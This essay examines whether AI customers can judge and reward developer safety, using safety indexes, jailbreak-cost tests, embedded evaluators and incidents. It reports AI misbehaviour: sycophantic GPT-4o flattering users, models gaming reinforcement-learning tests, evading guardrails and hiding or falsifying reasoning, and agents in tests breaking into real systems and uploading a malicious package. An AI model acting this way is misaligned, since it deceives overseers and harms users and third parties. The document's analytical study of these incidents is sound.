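A buyer can hide instructions in test emails and see whether an agent obeys them. If 300 such attacks all fail, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that this kind of attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. But an attacker who sends 10,000 emails could still succeed nearly 100 times, or could try a kind of attack the buyer didn't think of.

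Buyers can partly judge a developer's data protection by reading its contract. Some objected when Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days. But buyers have to rely on auditors or leaks to learn whether a developer follows its contract.

Harm to vulnerable users takes much longer to measure. Suppose one chatbot contributes to a serious mental health crisis in 1 of every 10,000 users each year, and another in 2 of every 10,000. Researchers who followed 120,000 users of each for a year would expect 12 cases and 24. That difference of 12 is only twice its standard error, √(12 + 24) = 6, so even a study this large could only just detect that one product was twice as harmful. By the end of the year, both developers would probably have replaced their models.

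Specialists can test some safeguards against catastrophic misuse. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

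This is probably the most useful comparison for a buyer, because FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions. It shows that developers can differ greatly in a kind of safety their customers never see. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came out months before the two models whose safeguards held, so age may explain part of the difference. How hard a safeguard is to break also doesn't show how much damage the model could then help cause.

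### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of whole companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from company documents, research, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0, and averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

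The table leaves out two of the six areas, risk assessment and governance. Z.ai is a Chinese developer and Mistral a French one.

| Company | Score | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | B- |
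| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | F | D |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | 0.65 | F | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. The institute seems to round scores down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and SpaceXAI missed a D- by 0.05. If five experts grade each of the six areas and one of them raises OpenAI's grade in one area by a full letter, OpenAI's overall score rises by 1/5 × 1/6 ≈ 0.03, enough for a C+. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 is less sensitive to a single expert's judgment, because one of the five would have to grade OpenAI nearly two letters higher in every area to erase it.

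The three leading companies get their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. We would expect this from Akerlof's argument if companies work hardest on what outsiders can see. Another, simpler explanation is that publishing a policy is easier than controlling such systems, which nobody yet knows how to do.

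The Index's biggest weakness is that it mostly grades what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. SpaceXAI, for example, stopped answering the survey and fell from a D to an F in the same edition. Its silence may have lowered its grade, but the experts also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

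A good grade for a developer's safety process doesn't guarantee that its models are safe. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all received a C+ for risk assessment, yet in FAR.AI's test Gemini's safeguards could be broken cheaply and the other two developers' could not. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

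Some indicators reflect the institute's own positions. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organized, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These are two of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights they would make up 1/5 × 1/6, or about 3 percent, of the overall score, so they can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

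A single grade also hides disagreements about what matters. Krishan points out that Anthropic, the top-rated company, was facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in a strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed about 120 people. Its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. A buyer who cared mainly about military use might well rank the companies differently.

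The experts doubted that buyers should give the differences much weight. One criticized companies for promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. None of the nine developers had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause real-world harm. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before developers disclosed that summer's security incidents, so the grades are already somewhat out of date.

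### Do the safer companies earn more?

Anthropic ranks first in both the Index and revenue, and OpenAI ranks second. SpaceXAI ranks below them on both measures, and the other companies don't publish comparable revenue.

Three companies can be ranked in six different orders, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. Revenue figures for all nine would reduce the role of luck, but they wouldn't establish cause and effect. Rich companies can afford more safety researchers and more people to write policies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest, but he declined to guess which.

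The match between the rankings is also recent. Anthropic led the previous Index, in winter 2025, with the same C+, but OpenAI earned more than twice as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew twelvefold while its grade stayed the same, so improved safety, at least as the Index measures it, can't explain that growth.

### What outside assessors add

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports their tests of the model's capability and safety. System cards often contain more detail than an outsider could obtain any other way. But the developer chooses the tests, and two developers rarely choose the same ones, so a buyer can't easily compare their results.

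Outside assessors can check some of this work, and a few have recently begun doing so from inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, an arrangement it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

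| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| METR | OpenAI | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Redactions, and rules on using what staff say |
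| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mostly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for passing tests.)

METR's first report under closer access at Anthropic shows what assessors can contribute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Faster progress matters for safety because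 it leaves less time to find the problems in each model.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the number was so close to 2.

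Readers still couldn't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and the categories of information it can remove are supposed to be narrow, including customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. But those categories can evidently contain the most important evidence. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, which gives Anthropic some reason not to abuse its right to redact.

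*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The complaint about independence looks weaker since METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's research, which included a comparison with the private report that a captive assessor would probably have left out. The complaint about authority is still correct, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

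OpenAI gives evaluators less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that they would have "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

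Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can talk to approved employees, but they can't publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Apollo is protected by its right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it breaks Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work.

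Financial ties could compromise these arrangements. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, though they accept free computing power. Goodfire is a business, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

The comparison suggests that Anthropic is more open than OpenAI, and openness is some evidence of safety because it is risky for a company with a lot to hide. But no assessor has yet examined both companies in the same way and published a comparison. The Chinese developers are even harder to compare. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all done without the companies' involvement. Anyone can test a downloaded model, but that doesn't show how its developer trains, monitors or uses its next one.

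### The models customers cannot buy

A well-behaved product is weak evidence that its developer is safe, because customers can test only released products and a developer can cause harm with a model it never sells. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who examine only the final version miss much of the risk, since a model could misbehave inside the company long before its release.

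The clearest warning about unreleased models comes from employees. On November 24, 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

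The sources described two technical problems. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may find ways to cheat, including by getting around its safety guardrails. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to spot bad behavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some employees think researchers can solve these problems. Others want the companies to use the models only internally, or to stop training new ones.

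Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had already delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

It is hard to know how widely employees share these fears. Both companies have thousands of staff, the sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few unhappy individuals, and neither company's reply denied the central claim. The article is little help to a buyer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT, because it describes similar problems at both companies without comparing how serious they are.

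Outside assessors have had access to some internal models but can tell the public little about them. Developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but METR could disclose only the non-public facts they approved. Transluce will test at least one internal-only OpenAI model and give the results to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its agreement forbids it to publish them.

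### Do buyers say that safety matters?

In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, 46 percent of businesses gave security and safety as a reason for switching models. Price was cited by 44 percent and performance by 42 percent, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

That survey is out of date, since few companies used AI agents in 2024, and its answers were ambiguous even then. A bank that worries about its customers' records and a parent who worries about a chatbot's effect on a child could both choose "security and safety". Most of the businesses probably had their own data in mind. Answering a survey also doesn't require a company to give anything up, and few managers want to say that they don't care about safety.

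A better survey would make people choose between products with prices. It could offer one agent for $100 a month and, for $110, an otherwise identical agent that is half as likely to help a criminal attack a stranger. If buyers chose the cheaper agent but paid an extra $10 when it halved the risk to their own files, we could tell that they would pay that much for their own safety but not for a stranger's.

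Buyers show little sign of being influenced by safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to put reputational pressure on companies. The institute gave SpaceXAI an F in July 2026, yet the company's share of business customers jumped in October. It might have gained more with a better grade, but the F evidently didn't deter these customers, who may not have known about it.

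### Are staff better judges than customers?

Employees know much more than customers about how a laboratory handles its models. If safety researchers keep leaving one company for another, they may have learned something that buyers can't see.

Some departures fit this idea. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

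But engineers change jobs for many reasons. Anthropic was smaller than its rivals and growing quickly, so it would have hired many of their people even if nobody cared about safety. Its shares were also rising fast in value. Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI in 2025 by offering them very large pay packages, and nobody took this as a sign that Meta was safer. To learn about safety from these moves, an outsider would need to look at safety researchers separately and know what each company had offered them.

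Complaints from staff are also hard to compare between companies. People who worry about AI may prefer to work at the company with the best reputation for safety. More of its employees may then resign in protest or talk to journalists, even if it is less dangerous than its rivals. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Buyers cannot conclude from his letter that Anthropic is less safe than a company where nobody writes such letters.

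Employees can also have reasons to keep quiet about their laboratory. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and its experts criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Employees who own shares in their laboratory could also lose money if they say something that damages it.

An employee's warning deserves more attention when the employee risks a lot to give it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back departing employees' shares. Kokotajlo could still have been wrong about the danger, but he was willing to give up far more to speak freely than any customer gives up by answering a survey.

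## Have customers punished unsafe conduct or rewarded caution?

Customers can also give up a product they like because of how its developer behaves. They had several occasions to do so between April 2025 and September 2026. Grok praised Hitler and later altered photographs to undress women and children. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users when it should have disagreed with them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Models from four developers broke into real computer systems during tests. Nobody can observe how many customers each company would have had without these events. The best available check is whether its customer numbers departed from their earlier trend, and what else happened in the same weeks that might explain a change.

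### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 4, 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days the chatbot was praising Hitler on X, the social network it is built into, and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), members of Congress wrote that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Its developer, then called xAI, apologized and blamed a software change.

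Less than a week later, xAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). According to The Forward's *Antisemitic memes fail to disqualify Elon Musk’s ‘MechaHitler’ bot* (2025), the department gave three other companies awards of the same size and had probably chosen all four before the posts appeared, so the contract may not show indifference to the posts.

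One buyer that did react was the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. It had been planning a deal for Grok, but the plan fell through because of the posts, according to a Wired report cited in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. The White House then told the agency to make Grok available as soon as possible, according to another Wired report, described in Landymore's *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI*. By late September any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents, under an 18-month agreement that GSA (2025) called its longest for AI.

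Private businesses showed no sign of leaving xAI. In Ramp's records, the number paying the company doubled in July. However, xAI had released Grok 4 the day after the worst posts, and a new model attracts trial customers regardless of its developer's conduct.

### Grok's sexualized images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000. That implies about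 23,000 in all, or between 18,000 and 28,000 with the usual margin of error.

Grok became more popular. In January it was among the App Store's ten most downloaded apps for the first time, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* notes that it was rising while critics called on Apple and Google to remove it, and Kantrowitz (2026) dates the surge in downloads to when news of the images broke.

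The app was already growing quickly, so the rise needs a comparison. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Grok's share of daily chatbot users at 12 percent in December and 15.2 percent in January. It had been 1.6 percent in January 2025. Extending that growth by one month gives two possible forecasts:

| Grok's share of daily users, January 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Forecast, if it kept gaining the same number of points a month | 12.9% |
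| Forecast, if it kept growing by the same percentage a month | 14.4% |
| Actual | 15.2% |

Grok beat both, though it beat the second only narrowly. So there is no sign of a boycott, and only weak evidence that the scandal attracted people. (A share of 17.8 percent, which appears in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), seems to come from the same data with every chatbot except the three largest left out.)

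An analyst quoted by Reuters attributed Grok's growth mainly to promotion on X. Apptopia found instead that Grok was mostly building its own audience. X's head of product announced record engagement on January 6, but American forces had captured Venezuela's president three days earlier, which would have sent people to X anyway.

The surge faded by spring, with downloads falling from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story*. This was more likely the end of a fad than a delayed punishment, because existing users mostly stayed. Sensor Tower figures in Barchart show monthly users falling by only 5 percent in the second quarter. X had also limited the feature that drew people in. It restricted image creation to paying users on January 8 and a week later stopped Grok's public account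 from showing real people in revealing clothing, although the separate Grok app and website still made sexual images in private. The company lost little revenue from those who left, since Fortune (2026) reports that only 1.6 percent of Grok's 117 million users were paying.

Governments reacted much faster than users. ICTbusiness' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok in January. Both countries lifted their bans within weeks. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on January 12, a week after first contacting X. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* lists further inquiries by Britain's data protection authority, the European Union and California. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, according to Lawfare.

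The penalties have come much more slowly. Ofcom's investigation reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law only in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In the meantime, Reuters had found that Grok would still sexualize pictures of people when the user said those people hadn't consented. The European Commission's investigation still had no outcome in December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle adds that X rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk in its own risk reports and never assessed Grok in them. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and customers learned this from leaked documents only after the harm was done.

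The US government hardly used Grok, but probably for reasons other than safety. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found more than 400 federal uses of AI with a named supplier. Three involved Grok and 234 involved OpenAI's models, a count that includes Microsoft Copilot. Those records cover 2025, when agencies could buy Grok under the 42-cent deal for only three months. A Pentagon source gave another reason, that Grok is "just not the best model out there". The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a Grok product because it didn't meet the department's requirements. But the Pentagon added Grok to its unclassified AI service and, in May 2026, to its classified networks. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, had raised concerns about the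 original award, with no visible effect on it.

Companies also avoided Grok at first, then began buying it. The security firm Netskope told Reuters that Grok's use at work had fallen from 5 in every 1,000 employees to 2. Yet the share of businesses on Ramp paying SpaceXAI doubled from about 3 percent in June to 6.3 percent in October, and Kharazian calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Better products explain this growth well. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a new model came out in late September. The safety upgrades may have reassured a few buyers, but the model could also work longer on its own, which is what programmers had been paying Anthropic and OpenAI for.

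### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version praised almost anything, including one user's plan to sell excrement on a stick and another's decision to give up their medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Users liked the new version in small trials. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trials and released it.

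Customers' ratings had therefore helped cause the problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already analyzed the human judgments that developers use to train models and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Public mockery made OpenAI reverse the update, but few customers seem to have left. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in early August. Its new image generator attracted many users that spring, so this growth could hide some losses. The update also lasted only three days, which gave it little time to drive customers away.

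The larger protest came when OpenAI removed the model. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, and many users wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave the model back to paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. By then only subscribers could choose it. If they made up 5 percent of users, as Fortune estimates for 2025, the share of those with a choice who picked GPT-4o was

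0.1 / 5 = 2 percent

which is small but not negligible. With 800 million weekly users, 0.1 percent is 800,000 people. Had they all canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $190 million a year, a little over 1 percent of its revenue at the time.

OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's constant validation had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The lawsuits probably gave the company a stronger financial reason to retire the model than customers did, since most customers who spoke up wanted to keep it.

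### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

Protesters are an unusual group, so experiments are a better guide to what ordinary users want. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models approved of what users had done about 50 percent more often than the advisers did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone.

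In their most realistic experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot that tended to take their side or one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again.

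These percentages describe average answers on a rating scale. A 13 percent rise might mean an average of 5.2 out of 7 instead of 4.6. It does not mean that 13 percent more people would come back. Participants talked to the chatbot only once. Some of the gap may come from participants' dislike of criticism, because the comparison chatbot was more likely to tell them they were wrong.

Even a small effect on loyalty would be valuable to a developer. If a share s of subscribers renews each month, the average subscription lasts

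1 / (1 − s)

months. With 90 percent renewing, that is 10 months. If flattery raised the share to 92 percent, it would be 12.5 months, and each subscriber would bring in a quarter more revenue. (Both rates are invented.) In the profit formula that Nelson used for canned tuna, flattery raises r, the chance that a buyer returns, although the product has become worse for the buyer.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found a similar preference in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more than one that challenged them, and they tended to consider the agreeable one unbiased and the challenging one biased. Users therefore can't be relied on to notice sycophancy and correct for it.

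An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave about 100 people factual questions and access to ChatGPT. Participants whose version was designed to agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it less, and relied on it less, than those who used the normal version. The study is small, but the different result makes sense because participants could look up the facts and catch the assistant agreeing with a mistake, whereas people asking about a personal quarrel can't look up who was right.

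Flattery seems to lose customers only when they notice it. The flattery in GPT-4o's April update was so crude that users posted screenshots of it for fun. A milder version might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over its terms. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for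 the Pentagon.

The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

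Consumers reacted on February 28, the day after Trump's order, when Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The tracking firm Sensor Tower found that US downloads of Claude rose 51 percent that day, and that almost four times as many people deleted ChatGPT as the day before. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order, and Sam Altman later admitted that this had looked opportunistic.

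The effect on ChatGPT's audience was probably much smaller than the effect on app rankings. If 0.1 percent of users delete an app on a normal day (an invented figure), it loses an extra 0.3 percent of its users on a day with four times as many deletions. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription.

Some of these people were also angry about other things. A campaign called QuitGPT had been asking people to cancel ChatGPT since early February, because OpenAI's president had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund and US immigration authorities used the company's technology. OpenAI had also just begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT, an idea Anthropic had mocked in Super Bowl commercials. A user who switched to Claude that weekend might have admired Anthropic's rules on weapons, disliked Trump, hated advertising or simply seen Claude in the news.

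Businesses had more to lose. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the company said more than 100 business customers had raised concerns. Its October prospectus still warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic had reason to stress these possible losses, because it had to prove harm in court and because companies selling shares disclose even unlikely risks.

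Other growth more than offset any such losses. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled between February and April, and it overtook OpenAI in business customers that spring. This is weak evidence that customers rewarded Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, because its adoption had already risen by almost 3 percentage points in January, before the public confrontation. In its own account of the change of leader, Ramp discusses models, prices, outages and computing capacity. A company may spend thousands of dollars per programmer on Claude Code because it helps them write software, whether or not the company has an opinion on autonomous weapons.

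The refusal's direct cost was small. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the full $200 million Pentagon contract was worth little more than one day's sales. Civilian agencies also made little use of Claude, which accounted for 26 of the federal uses that Reuters counted. When Anthropic signed the contract in July 2025, $200 million was more than two weeks of revenue. Refusing would have been harder then, and a developer that sold mainly to governments might not have survived it.

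### The break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real companies' computers. Developers test hacking skill by giving a model a simulated network to break into. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems instead. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

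Anthropic blamed both the configuration error and the models' behavior. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September, concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

| Developer | What became public | Share of businesses paying it on Ramp |
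|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four cases, with an analysis of the models' behavior | 43.8% in August, 43.7% in September, 44.8% in October |
| OpenAI | Agents left a test environment and hacked other systems | 39.8%, then 40.6% and 40.6% |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | No monthly figures for the period |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | No comparable figures |

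The Google and Meta rows come from *The Indian Express* and CNN, which reported the companies' confirmations in September and August. The September adoption figures are calculated from the monthly changes that Kharazian gives for October.

Anthropic's adoption had been rising by more than 1 point a month in early summer. It then stood still from August to September, just when the company was making its disclosures, while OpenAI gained 0.8 points. A small penalty could produce this pattern. At the start of the year Anthropic was losing about 4 percent of its business customers a month. If the disclosures had raised that to 5 percent, its adoption share would have fallen by an extra

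0.01 × 43.8 ≈ 0.4 points

in a month, which is about a third of the slowdown. Ramp's data can't exclude the possibility that one customer in a hundred left because of the break-ins.

Other explanations for the pause in Anthropic's growth are stronger. OpenAI had cut prices and released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, while users were complaining about new versions of Claude Opus. OpenAI's models had also broken into real systems, yet its adoption rose. Anthropic's growth resumed in October though nothing about the incidents had changed, so if customers were punishing Anthropic, they stopped after about two months.

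Buyers had at least some selfish reason to care. If a company gave Claude access to the internet and the agent attacked another firm, the company might have to pay for the damage. But the known victims had bought nothing from the developers involved, and customers have the least reason to act on harm to outsiders. Many buyers may also have thought the break-ins were laboratory accidents that could not happen with the product they used.

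Regulators may still make disclosure expensive. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, five times the value of the lost Pentagon contract.

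That report did not name Google or Meta, although both confirmed break-ins. The Commission may have chosen the two companies with the most powerful agents or the most serious cases. If it instead chose them by how much they had published, developers would learn to publish less.

### Offence, politics and risk

Of these episodes, the break-ins had the smallest visible effect on sales. If customers responded to actual risk, the effect should have been the largest, because the break-ins involved the strongest models, real victims and behavior that the developer itself called reckless. They are also the closest thing so far to evidence about losing control of an AI system.

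Anyone could see what was wrong with Grok's pictures. That explains the reaction of regulators and newspapers better than the reaction of customers. Ofcom opened its investigation less than two weeks after the pictures began appearing in large numbers, but Grok's audience grew in the same month. Many people who were disgusted by the pictures had probably never used Grok, so they had no subscription to cancel.

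Political sympathy helps explain the sharpest shifts toward and away from particular labs, including why people installed Claude and deleted ChatGPT in a single weekend and why the White House wanted Grok back in federal offices. It also explains the heaviest penalty any buyer imposed over safety, which fell on Anthropic for restricting the use of its models. However, the weekend protest required very little of those who took part, and business spending shows no similar shift.

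GPT-4o's users defended it because it made them feel better, even if it impaired their judgment. Self-interest probably explains more of customers' behaviour than offence, politics or concern about risk. Programmers bought Grok when its coding tool improved, and they kept buying Claude after the break-ins because it still wrote good code.

These are only a few famous cases, and most happened around the time of a new model or price cut, so modest customer reactions could have gone unnoticed. Customers may also care more about safety than their purchases suggest but see no safer product that does the same work.

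Formal reviews were better than individual choice at keeping out an unsuitable product. GSA left Grok out of its 2025 deals while its safety staff were still evaluating it, and the Department of Veterans Affairs rejected Grok for failing to meet written requirements, though nobody has said whether those requirements concerned safety. Such reviews protect people only as long as the buyer's leaders accept the results, and the White House overruled GSA within weeks.

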